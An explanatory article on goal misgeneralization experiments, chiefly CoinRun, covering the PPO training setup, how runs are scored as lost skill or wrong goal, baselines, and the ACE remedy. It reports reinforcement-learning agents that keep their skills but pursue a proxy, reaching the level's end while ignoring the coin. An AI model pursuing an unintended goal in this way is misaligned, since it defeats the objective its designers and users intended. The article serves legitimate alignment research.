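# Goal misgeneralization experiments in CoinRun, Maze and Keys and Chests

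## What the experiments set out to test

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system, in situations unlike those of its training, keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The best-known demonstrations come from small video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to reach a coin in one game, to reach a piece of cheese in another and to open chests in a third, each with a reward that matched the task. The researchers then moved the objects or changed how many there were. The agents still played skillfully but often passed up the thing that had earned them reward. An agent that misses a coin may just be playing badly, so the experiments can demonstrate goal misgeneralization only if an observer can tell a lost skill from a wrong goal.

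The project began in 2021 at AI Safety Camp, which brings new collaborators together for a few months of research. The team was Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau, and Lauro Langosco worked with them from outside. Lee Sharkey, whose own camp team was studying the inner workings of a CoinRun agent, became a co-author. In May, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) posted a preprint, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which they presented as the first explicit experimental demonstration of the failure. On June 23 Koch, under the username jbkjr, and Langosco explained the results to alignment researchers in a forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021). An agent has "objective robustness" if its objective survives a change of surroundings, and these agents lacked it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had advised the project, proposed the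 name "goal misgeneralization" for the failure. The paper appeared under that name in July 2022 at ICML, a large machine learning conference. David Krueger was now a co-author, and Le was no longer listed.

### How the agents learn

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation (here the pixels of the game's screen), takes an action such as jumping or moving right, and receives a numerical reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In these experiments it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions leading to more reward become more likely.

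Training increases the discounted return, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, in which a factor $\gamma$ just below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Koch and Langosco's team set $\gamma$ to 0.999. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) had chosen the same value when they introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, because an optimal player needs 50 to 500 steps to finish a level. At 0.999, a coin 500 steps away still counts for about 61% of its value. At 0.99 it would count for less than 1%, so the agent would have little incentive to finish a long level.

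Reward shapes the agent only during training. On the test levels the network stays fixed, so the agent acts on what it learned in training, and it may pursue something other than what it was rewarded for.

The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO is an actor-critic method: the network has one output, the actor, that gives a probability for each action, and another, the critic, that estimates future reward from the current state. The algorithm alternates between play and revision. After a stretch of play it computes an advantage $\hat{A}_t$ for each action taken, meaning how much better things went than the critic had predicted, and makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. To keep one lucky stretch from overturning the policy, it maximizes

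$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and $\epsilon$ was 0.2 in the game experiments. If the old policy jumped with probability 10% and the jump paid off, the formula stops rewarding any increase beyond 12%. Larger changes can still happen; *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes clipping as a discouragement and not a hard limit. The critic meanwhile learns by shrinking the squared error of its predictions, and a small bonus for randomness keeps the agent exploring. In the agents that Koch and colleagues trained, actor and critic share most of one image-processing network. Only the actor chooses moves, so the two can in principle come to favor different things.

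### Why the games have endless levels

An agent trained on a few fixed levels can score well by memorizing a route through each. Cobbe and Klimov's team observed that agents that had mastered ten levels of a game often failed badly on the eleventh, and built CoinRun to measure the problem. A program generates each level from a random number, so researchers can train agents on one set of levels and test them on another. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new ones, and with one standard network the gap was still noticeable at 16,000 training levels.

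CoinRun then became the first game in Procgen, a suite of 16 games with a practically unlimited supply of levels, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Layout, artwork and enemy positions all vary from level to level. The researchers found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before their scores on new levels caught up with their scores on training levels. They also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels. Those agents became competent at the first several levels, but almost nothing they had learned carried over when the levels were put in random order.

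The goal misgeneralization experiments adapt Procgen games and, unless stated otherwise, train agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which takes about 30 hours on one graphics processor. With that many levels, memorized routes are unlikely to explain any of the agents' behavior in testing.

Training on varied levels only protects against memorizing the features that vary. In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so training on more levels doesn't teach an agent whether the goal is to get the coin or to reach the far right. Earlier CoinRun studies could not have revealed a confusion between the two because they drew training and test levels from the same distribution. Koch and Langosco's team kept the levels varied but changed a feature that had stayed the same during training.

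### Two ways to fail

Levels altered in this way are out of distribution, meaning they come from a different range of situations than the training levels. In the slides for their ICML talk, Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed two ways a CoinRun agent can fail on such levels. The first is a capability failure, in which the agent's skill did not carry over when the researchers changed the contrast of the image it receives. The second is goal misgeneralization. When the researchers left the image intact but moved the coin, the agent still cleared the obstacles but ran past the coin to the end of the level.

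*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper published a few months after the ICML one, gives a parallel pair of examples. An agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order alongside an expert that knew the order. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck. When it was paired with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed its partner competently and lost reward. Shah's team also explicitly requires that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal at test time, which the ICML paper leaves implicit. Without that requirement, an agent that could not reach a moved coin would look as if it were not pursuing the coin.

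Koch and colleagues give a practical reason for separating the two failures. They argue that an incompetent agent can cause accidents but only limited harm, while an agent that competently pursues a wrong objective can steer toward arbitrarily bad states and becomes more dangerous as its skill grows. The claimed limit still allows serious harm, since their own example of an accident is a self-driving car that fails to brake. Their argument about skill is stronger, but a platform game can't test it because the worst outcome there is a missed coin.

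The working definition runs as follows. An agent trains on a reward $R$, the intended objective, and then acts out of distribution. Goal misgeneralization occurs if it now earns little of $R$ because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward $R'$, its behavioral objective. (The 2022 paper adds a formal version, which compares how well goal-directed and aimless policies explain an agent's path.)

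The word "appears" needs qualification, because anything can appear to optimize something. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which used the term "behavioral objective" earlier, pointed out that anything has one in a trivial sense. For example, a bottle cap perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Koch and colleagues exclude such cases with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. The description "it heads for the far right" meets this test because it can be used to predict the agent's path through levels nobody has seen yet, while "it does whatever it does" is no help in predicting anything.

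Later work suggests that goals in this modest sense can reasonably describe how small agents behave out of distribution. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents with PPO to reach objects of particular colors and shapes in generated mazes, then gave each agent pairs of objects to choose between. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, and predicted which object the agent would reach more often in the rest. The predictions were right about 90% of the time, although nothing in training had required consistent choices between objects.

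### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with reward misspecification, in which the designer writes down the wrong reward. In both cases the agent behaves in an unintended way, but that behavior scores highly under a misspecified reward, whereas under goal misgeneralization the reward is correct and the agent scores poorly on it. Suppose a designer wanted the agent to collect the coin but rewarded it for every step to the right. An agent that ran past a moved coin to the far wall would earn nearly the maximum reward, and the designer would be at fault. In the actual game, only the coin gives a reward, so the same run earns nothing.

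If the coin is always at the end of the level in training, the agent's rewards fit "reach the end" as well as "reach the coin", and the agent has no way to tell which was meant. A skeptic can object that this makes the test unfair. Koch and colleagues accept the ambiguity and regard it as the central problem. They compare it to a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a reward from observed behavior, where many different rewards explain the same behavior in a fixed environment. Calling the reward "correct" therefore means that it scores behavior as intended on every level, including the altered ones, whether or not the training levels contain enough information to recover it. The ambiguity does limit what a failure shows about the agent. Running to the wall fits one of several reasonable interpretations of the training rewards, and the experiments show which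 interpretation this kind of training produces.

Langosco and colleagues state that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization. Mesa-optimization occurs when training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, which internally searches possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the network.

The experiments nonetheless draw heavily on the paper that coined the term. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that trains in mazes where every door is red and earns reward for reaching a door. Later it enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It might reliably navigate to the doors or to the red objects. The game experiments record the agent's path, which would look the same whether it came from internal search or a set of learned habits.

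### What makes the failure possible

Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training levels must vary enough to teach robust skills, since an agent that has only memorized action sequences will show a capability failure on altered levels instead. Second, there must be a proxy, a goal that correlates with the intended objective in training but diverges from it at test. In CoinRun, the proxy is reaching the end of the level. The 2021 preprint listed the existence of a proxy and its later divergence as separate conditions.

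An agent trained under both conditions could still learn to pursue the coin. But according to the preprint, both are easy to satisfy, because nearly every real task calls for varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. Whether the failure occurs then depends largely on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

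Koch and colleagues, following Hubinger's team, expect this leaning to favor proxies for several reasons. A proxy may be simpler than the real objective, because "keep going right" requires less of a network than recognizing a coin wherever it lies. It may also be denser. CoinRun gives a reward only at the end of a level, while progress to the right is visible at every step. This could plausibly matter under PPO, because a critic that has learned to predict more reward farther right will credit each rightward move with an advantage long before any coin appears. When the intended objective is hard to predict from what the agent sees, training initially favors an easily predicted proxy, though a larger network may be able to overcome this.

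"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses human evolution as an illustration. Selection favored genetic fitness, yet people mostly pursue food, friendship and love, which tracked fitness in ancestral conditions. A taste for high-calorie food now often leads to obesity. Evolution is very different from gradient-based training, as the paper notes, so the comparison illustrates the pattern but isn't evidence that PPO behaves the same way.

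The listed reasons were hypotheses, and the original experiments did not isolate how much each contributed. Brown and Young's maze experiments provide some of the missing measurements. Some features of a training goal dominated their agents' choice of new objects, while others hardly mattered. When agents trained on two goals in turn, preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that were no longer rewarded.

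## Building the CoinRun test

CoinRun is a side-scrolling platform game. The character starts at the far left of a level, and the only reward is 10 points for touching a coin at the far right. Stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms along the way can kill the character. The episode ends when the character reaches the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. Each episode is one level with one coin, so an average score of 7 means the agent got the coin in seven out of ten levels.

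The agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel color image centered on the character and showing only the surrounding part of the level. At each step it picks one of 15 actions, some of which do the same thing.

### One change to the levels

Koch and colleagues trained their agents on the standard game. For the test, they placed the coin at a random spot that the character could reach and left the rest of the game unchanged.

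The coin has to be reachable for a miss to be evidence about the agent's goal. Some reachable coins are still harder to get than others, because standard levels give an agent little reason to practice walking back to the left. Passing up a coin on the next platform is therefore better evidence about the agent's goal than failing to return for one it has overshot. The altered levels also have no coin at the end, which the agent never encountered in training.

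### The training recipe

The settings come almost unchanged from the Procgen paper by Cobbe and colleagues, and the code builds on a public PyTorch implementation by Hojoon Lee. The 30-hour training runs used a V100, an Nvidia data-center processor.

| Setting | Value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | hard | Procgen's default; easy mode needs about an eighth of the computing |
| Training levels | 100,000 | makes memorized routes useless |
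| Training steps | 200 million | gives the agent time to master the game |
| Parallel games | 4 workers with 64 copies each | supplies varied experience for each revision |
| Steps per copy between revisions | 256 | sets how much play each revision draws on |
| Use of each batch | 3 passes, 8 minibatches per pass | gets several adjustments out of the same play |
| Learning rate | 0.0005, with the Adam optimizer | sets the size of each adjustment |
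| Discount γ | 0.999 | keeps a distant coin worth pursuing |
| Advantage parameter λ | 0.95 | balances observed rewards against the critic's predictions |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 | rewards the policy for staying somewhat random |
| Clip range ε | 0.2 | discourages large changes to the policy |
| Reward normalization | on | keeps rewards on a steady scale |
| Network | IMPALA-style convolutional | turns the image into action probabilities and a value estimate |
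| Memory | none | makes each action depend on the current image alone |

With these settings, each revision uses 65,536 steps of play, and a full run contains about 3,050 revisions. In the original version of CoinRun, an agent played about 2 million levels in 256 million steps. At that pace, a run of 200 million steps would contain roughly 1.6 million episodes, or about 16 for each training level, all with the coin at the right-hand end.

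The goal test depends on a highly skilled agent, and the choice of network strongly affects skill. The IMPALA design is a convolutional network, which scans the image for local patterns, and it is deeper than the small networks common in earlier game research. One of those smaller networks almost completely failed to train on Procgen. In the original CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues found that IMPALA networks trained on 16,000 levels solved 97.8% of new ones, while the smaller design solved 87.6%.

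The entropy bonus encourages exploration, and in the original CoinRun experiments, agents with a larger bonus also did better on new levels. But it also keeps the policy somewhat random, so at test time the agent can either sample each action from the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared the two methods on new CoinRun levels in easy mode. The same trained networks scored 5.72 when sampling and 3.57 when taking the most probable action, hardly better than the 3.28 for purely random actions. Those networks had trained for only 8 million steps on 200 levels, so the gap may well be smaller for an agent that has mastered the game. Anyone repeating the test should still choose the method in advance.

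### Playing without memory

The network takes a single frame as input and keeps no information between steps, so the same image always produces the same action probabilities.

Seeing only a still image makes the game harder to play, because the agent cannot tell whether the character is rising or falling. Cobbe and colleagues noted that an agent needs to know its velocity to act optimally, and in the original CoinRun they painted two small squares in a corner of the image to indicate it. The Procgen version, which the goal tests use, leaves the squares out. This handicap seems tolerable, since results in most Procgen games were about the same when Cobbe and colleagues gave agents four frames at a time or a recurrent network that can remember.

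Memory matters more for interpreting a missed coin. Once the coin has scrolled out of view, nothing in the agent's input indicates that it exists, so even an agent that went after every coin it saw would continue to the end of the level after overshooting one. The CoinRun team had met this problem in their own harder variant, which scatters several coins over larger levels and sometimes requires the agent to retrace its steps. They gave that agent a recurrent network because it needed memory to explore well. The informative moments in the single-coin test are therefore those when the coin is on the screen and the agent could go to it.

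### What the agent does

In a typical test episode, the character runs right, jumps the chasms and gets past the saws and enemies as it did in training. If the coin is directly in its path, the character touches it and the episode ends with full reward. If the coin is elsewhere, such as on a platform above, the character usually runs on to the right-hand end of the level, where, according to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, it jumps.

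In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same numbers of levels and steps. They show an episode in which the agent keeps jumping against the right wall. The coin is still visible behind the agent, so forgetting can't explain this behavior, but a lack of practice at turning back might.

Koch and colleagues report that the agent generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident but often missed it and continued to the end of the level. In the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues add that the result was consistent across random seeds, so it did not depend on one unlucky set of initial weights. In the later replication, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a policy that moved and jumped to the right regardless of what was on the screen.

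jbkjr and Langosco also tested a network that an earlier article, *Understanding RL Vision*, had made public, and found that it behaved just like their own. In a comment under their post, Jacob Hilton, a co-author of the Procgen paper, pointed out that the published network had been trained on the original CoinRun, with the velocity squares, while the altered levels came from the Procgen version, so it faced two changes at once. The missing squares could have made it less capable, but it still reached the end of the level, so the extra change probably doesn't undermine the check.

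Hilton had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. Shah considered CoinRun an especially clear case of an agent with robust skills but a goal that was not robust. Shah had advised the project and so was not an independent judge, but no comment under the post disputed the basic result.

### Why the agent heads right

In the 2021 preprint, Koch and colleagues attribute the result to the proxy being simple in terms of actions, because moving right works in every training level, whatever is on the screen.

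A measurement from the Procgen paper fits this explanation. Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy with its observations masked to find out what score takes no real skill. In CoinRun it scored 5 out of 10, so an agent can complete about half of the standard levels before it learns to use what it sees. To complete the rest, it has to recognize saws, enemies and chasms, but it never has to recognize the coin. The score shows that training could have happened this way, but doesn't prove that it did.

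In the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues keep the "move right" explanation but make it part of a more general one. The training levels leave the task underspecified because they fit more than one goal, and the learner's inductive biases determine which one it learns. This claim is safer because it holds whether the agent has merely acquired a habit of pressing right or has learned to seek the wall it sees at the end of each level. Their analysis of the critic found that the wall strongly influenced its value estimates, which gives some support to the second possibility.

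One commenter on the 2021 post, adamShimi, questioned how far simplicity could explain the results. The researchers had also used simplicity to explain why a maze agent went to the upper right corner, but adamShimi thought that finding a corner was much more complex than always moving right. If simplicity explains the results, then the simpler a proxy is relative to the intended goal, the more counterexamples the agent should need to unlearn it. In CoinRun the proxy looked much simpler than the goal, yet moving the coin in a small share of training levels changed the agent's behavior considerably.

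### Is the test fair?

The test is arguably unfair, since running to the end correctly solved the task the agent trained on. Nobody raised this objection in the comments on the 2021 post.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, provide a way to state the objection exactly. Let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the discounted reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under the intended reward $R$, and let $\tilde{R}$ be the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

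$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level that doesn't distinguish the proxy from the intended goal never gives a training signal against pursuing the proxy as well as possible. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose training finds a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one such policy pursues the proxy at test time and does badly on the intended goal.

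In standard CoinRun, $\alpha$ is effectively zero, so the condition holds even when $\varepsilon$ is zero. The theorem establishes only that training can produce such a policy, not how likely this is, because the proof sets aside inductive bias. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, the problem can't be fixed by choosing different levels and needs another remedy, such as letting the agent ask an expert when a situation is unfamiliar.

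Koch and colleagues base their comparison with inverse reinforcement learning partly on work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who separated two sources of ambiguity about the reward behind observed behavior. Some rewards lead to the same behavior in every environment, as when one is double the other. Other rewards would lead to different behavior, but only in environments the observer has never watched. In CoinRun, the learning agent is in the observer's position, and it has never seen the levels that would distinguish the coin from the wall. Amin and Singh showed that watching an agent in environments that work differently can reduce this second kind of ambiguity, which suggests moving the coin in some training levels.

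*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al.) lists inductive bias and random effects, such as the initial weights, as possible causes of an agent learning the wrong goal. Because the CoinRun result held across seeds, chance is the weaker explanation. PPO with this kind of network appears to systematically favor reaching the end of the level, at least in this game. A different learner might have favored the coin after the same training.

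The objection also doesn't cover every known case. In Monster Gridworld, another experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster hits it. Shields protect it from monsters but earn no points. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields when it could have collected more apples. Its training had contained the information needed to tell the goals apart, since it had been rewarded for apples and never for shields. But favoring shields had worked well enough in short episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly as intended.

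CoinRun can't support that kind of conclusion. It doesn't show whether an agent would learn the wrong goal despite evidence for the right one, and the agent didn't misread its training data. The objection doesn't undermine the separation of skill and goal, however. When the coin was in an unfamiliar place, the agent could have hesitated or run into a saw, but it generally kept playing competently toward a place that gave it no reward.

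## Scoring runs as lost skill or wrong goal

A few videos can show that the CoinRun agent is able to clear every obstacle and still run past the coin. Measuring how often this happens requires deciding, for each run where the agent doesn't get the coin, whether it played badly or competently went somewhere else.

### Why reward can't settle it

An agent scores zero whether it falls into the first chasm or crosses the whole level and jumps against the far wall until time runs out. The randomly selected recordings in *coinrun videos* show an agent that still skillfully dodges monsters and obstacles, goes to the end of the level and earns nothing when the episode times out.

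Average scores don't show the difference either. Two agents that each collect the coin in 60% of levels both average 6 points, even if one died in all the remaining levels and the other reached the wall in all of them. A high score is also ambiguous, since an agent heading for the wall will sometimes run into the coin.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested a remedy and used reward to measure how well it worked. Their CoinRun agent, trained with the coin always at the end of the level, could hand individual moves over to an expert agent when it was unsure what to do. On 1,000 levels with the coin placed at random, it got the coin more often with help than without, and Trinh and colleagues concluded that asking for help can mitigate goal misgeneralization. The scores alone don't establish that, because an expert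 that takes over at a ledge may raise the average by guiding the agent to the coin or just by saving it from a fall. Watching the runs gave better evidence about the goal. The agent rarely asked for help when it met the coin halfway, and asked most often at the far right wall, after getting there safely.

Armstrong and colleagues define the failure in a way that brings in the proxy as well as the task. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the training levels and $\mathcal{E}'$ the test levels, and let $\pi^{R}$ be a policy that maximizes a reward $R$. An agent with policy $\pi$ misgeneralizes if there is a second reward $R'$ for which

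$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}$$

On the training levels, the agent behaves like a maximizer of both $R$ and the proxy reward $R'$, but on the test levels it behaves like a maximizer of $R'$ only. In CoinRun, the agent receives $R'$ when it first reaches the right-hand end. A low test score on $R$ is not enough to score a run as a wrong goal, because that also requires evidence that the agent succeeds at the proxy.

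### Two counts from two sets of levels

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying how often the coin was in a random place during training. They sorted runs by how they ended and reported two frequencies for each agent.

The capability count uses levels like those the agent trained on, where the coin is typically at the end. A run counts as a capability failure if the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. The goal count uses the test levels, where the coin is in a random place. A run counts as goal misgeneralization if the agent reaches the end without getting the coin.

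It makes sense to measure skill on ordinary levels because they are non-distinguishing in the sense of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Pursuing the proxy can't explain a failure there, so the failure must come from a lack of skill. The goal count also checks skill, because the agent has to get past the obstacles to reach the end. If moving the coin made the agent worse at getting past them, more runs would end in death and the goal count would fall.

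The counts come from different levels, so they can't be added to get a total failure rate. Suppose an agent fails on 5% of the ordinary levels and misgeneralizes on 35% of the random-coin levels. The other 65% of random-coin runs include deaths as well as coins. The number of deaths can't be worked out from the 5%, because a coin in an odd place may lead the agent into trouble that it never met in training.

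The goal rule also looks only at how a run ends, so it can put a run in the wrong group:

| What happens on a random-coin level | Reward | Counts as goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes for the coin and gets it | 10 | no |
| The agent heads for the end and bumps into the coin | 10 | no |
| The agent passes the coin and reaches the end | 0 | yes |
| The agent jumps for the coin, misses, and carries on to the end | 0 | yes |
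| The agent passes the coin and then dies | 0 | no |
| The agent dies before the coin comes into view | 0 | no |
| The agent gets stuck on the way | 0 | no |

A missed jump for the coin makes the count too high, and a death after passing the coin makes it too low. Both errors should be rare for a highly skilled agent, which is another reason to train for 200 million steps before testing.

Runs in which the agent gets stuck are harder to interpret. Armstrong and colleagues show a level in which the coin lies on an edge with monsters behind it. Their standard agent stays at the left of the level and never goes near the coin, so by the rules above the run looks like lost skill. They attribute the failure to the agent's goal, because the monsters block the way to the right-hand end but not the way to the coin. An agent that they had retrained to seek the coin went straight to it, which shows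 that the coin was within reach. But this is a single hand-picked level, and the retrained agent differed from the standard one in more than its goal.

### What an indifferent agent would score

An agent that ignores the coin can still touch it by accident if it lies in the agent's path. Before interpreting a hit or a miss, a researcher needs an ignore-the-object baseline, an estimate of how often such an agent would touch the coin.

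Langosco and colleagues estimated the failure rate of a fully misgeneralizing policy by making the coin invisible and measuring how often an agent would still have captured it. This is a good control in principle, because it hides the coin without affecting the agent's skill at jumping and dodging.

Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level misgeneralized less often than the baseline. This complicates the claim that the agent ignores the coin, because a completely indifferent agent should have matched the baseline. The agent may have a weak tendency to go for the coin, perhaps because it touched a coin at the end of every successful training run. The gap could also come from how runs are counted. The count of goal misgeneralization leaves out runs in which the agent misses the coin and then dies. If the baseline includes every miss, these deaths alone would put the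 agent below it, but it is unclear from the published description whether it does.

Trinh and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary. They trained a controller on random-coin levels to decide, at each step, whether their standard agent or the expert should act. A controller given the game's image called the expert in 11.4% of steps with a coin present and in none without one. A controller given only the standard agent's internal features called the expert in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. They took this to mean that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. That may be too strong, because many of the levels had the coin on a ledge. Detecting ledges therefore worked well, and the controller had little need to learn to detect a faint trace of the coin in the features.

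An agent that slightly favors the coin but strongly favors the end of the level is still pursuing the wrong goal, so goal misgeneralization doesn't require total indifference to the coin. It is fair to say that the agent "generally ignores the coin", but the evidence doesn't support "completely ignores".

The baseline also depends on where coins can appear, so each version of the test needs its own baseline. DeepMind's replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* confirmed that an agent trained in the default setting typically ignores a coin in the middle of the level. A coin there may be easier or harder to hit by accident than one placed anywhere the character can reach. Mazes need a similar correction, because the only path to one object may lead through another.

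### The 50,000-level comparison

In the largest published count, Armstrong and colleagues tested their standard agent on 50,000 random-coin levels, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. Taken alone, this rate might suggest that the agent was pursuing the coin in most levels.

Their scripted baseline agent switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right, and it got 55.50%. With so many levels, random sampling shifts each rate by less than half a percentage point, so the 3.63-point difference between these two agents is real. With 1,000 levels, the number Trinh and colleagues used, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

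A real difference in how often two agents get the coin can reflect skill rather than goals. The scripted agent ignores monsters and chasms as well as the coin, so Armstrong and colleagues point out that the standard agent's advantage could come entirely from staying alive and not getting stuck. They settled the question by looking at the standard agent's behavior, as in the episode where it keeps jumping against the right wall. They also note that their score differs considerably from the one in the 2022 paper. According to them, one of that paper's authors confirmed that the baselines were different and considered the new scoring method reasonable.

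Armstrong's team then tested two agents trained with their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The "prudent" version got the coin in 65.42% of levels and the full version in 71.70%.

| Agent | Coin reached | Points above baseline | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted rightward agent | 55.50% | 0 | 0% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 | 8% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 | 22% |
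| ACE agent | 71.70% | 16.20 | 36% |

The last column is calculated from the published rates, and Armstrong and colleagues do not report it. It divides each agent's lead over the scripted agent by the largest possible lead, 44.50 points. For the standard agent, that is 3.63 / 44.50, or about 8%.

The calculation assumes that a perfect coin-seeker would succeed in every level and that the scripted agent performs as an agent indifferent to the coin would. Both assumptions are debatable. If a coin-seeker with this amount of training could reach only 90% of the coins, the shares would rise to about 11%, 29% and 47%. If the standard agent were indifferent to the coin, its 59.13% would be the right baseline for a skilled player, and the two ACE agents would have closed about 15% and 31% of the gap.

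Armstrong and colleagues describe the ACE agent's lead over the baseline as more than four times the standard agent's. That is correct, but the ratio is high partly because the standard agent's lead was tiny. The standard agent collected 59 coins per hundred levels and missed about 20,400 in total, while the ACE agent collected 72 per hundred and missed about 14,150. The paper doesn't break down the misses into deaths, stuck runs and runs that reached the far end, so it is unclear from the totals how much of the improvement came from a better goal.

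### How ACE chooses a goal

The ACE agent starts with ordinary CoinRun training and learns which situations bring a reward. Its input is the last two frames and a bar whose shade of gray encodes the action it took.

It then visits 50 random-coin levels, moving mainly to the right, and saves the images from the first 50 steps of each. It receives no reward in these levels, so the images are unlabelled. They still show something new, because the coin and the end of the level can now appear separately.

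ACE compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and forms two hypotheses about the reward. In this experiment, $R_0$ corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and $R_1$ to getting the coin. The algorithm is proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues say only that it relies on unlabelled data and "diversification", which means training several models that use different features. DivDis, a published method they cite, shows one way this can work. It trains one network with several outputs and adds a penalty when one output's predictions on the unlabelled data carry information about another's. All the outputs still have to fit the labelled examples, so the penalty pushes them to disagree on the unlabelled ones.

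The prudent agent maximizes the average of $R_0$ and $R_1$. For the full ACE agent, a person looks at two images, each typical of a high score under one hypothesis, and picks the right one, which provides one bit of information. The agent then trains on random-coin levels for another 100,000 steps, 1/2,000 of the standard agent's training, with $R_1$ as its reward instead of the game's reward.

The single bit from a person matters a lot because nothing in standard training distinguishes the coin from the wall. ACE contributes the question the person answers, by narrowing the possible goals to two that are easy to tell apart at a glance. The prudent agent's 65.42% is the better measure of what ACE achieves without that answer.

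The comparison with the standard agent is also uneven. The ACE agents practiced on random-coin levels, while the standard agent first saw them in the test. The ACE agents also saw two frames instead of one, which shows movement and could make them better at jumping. Part of their lead may therefore come from skill. The clearest sign of a changed goal is again a single run, in which the ACE agent turns back and gets the coin in the level where the standard agent stays at the right wall.

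Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, two of the paper's five authors, co-founded Aligned AI, which developed ACE. *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough* (Kahn, Fortune, 2023) reported that the company had applied for a patent and had raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million. Armstrong told Kahn that half as many example levels already gave good progress, and that the goal was to need none. He and Gorman thus had a financial interest in the result, and outside researchers can't rerun the method because its details are secret. But anyone can check the figures for the standard and scripted agents by training or writing such agents and repeating the count.

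### Random play and the choice of action

Kahn also wrote that the standard agent did only about 4% better than an agent "performing random actions". But that scripted agent was far from random, because all its moves went to the right. Keshari found that random play scores 3.28 on ordinary levels in easy mode, which means it gets the coin in about a third of them.

Keshari calls this score the random floor and recommends measuring it for every Procgen result, on the same levels and with the same code used for the trained agent. In a goal test, the floor helps show whether the agent has any meaningful skill, and the ignore-the-object baseline helps show whether it is pursuing the object.

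An agent needs to do more than barely beat a baseline to be suitable for a goal test. Keshari's briefly trained CoinRun agents scored well above random play but only slightly above the policy that Cobbe and colleagues trained without letting it see the screen. If an agent at that level were tested, nobody could tell whether it had kept its skill.

An agent that does well on its training levels may still do badly on new ones. In Heist, the game that Langosco's team adapted for Keys and Chests, Keshari's agents completed 69% of their training levels after 25 million steps. On new levels of the same kind they completed 30%, about the same as random play. Those agents had trained on only 200 levels, so the result doesn't cast doubt on an agent trained on 100,000, but it shows why a researcher should check the agent on new, unaltered levels before moving any objects.

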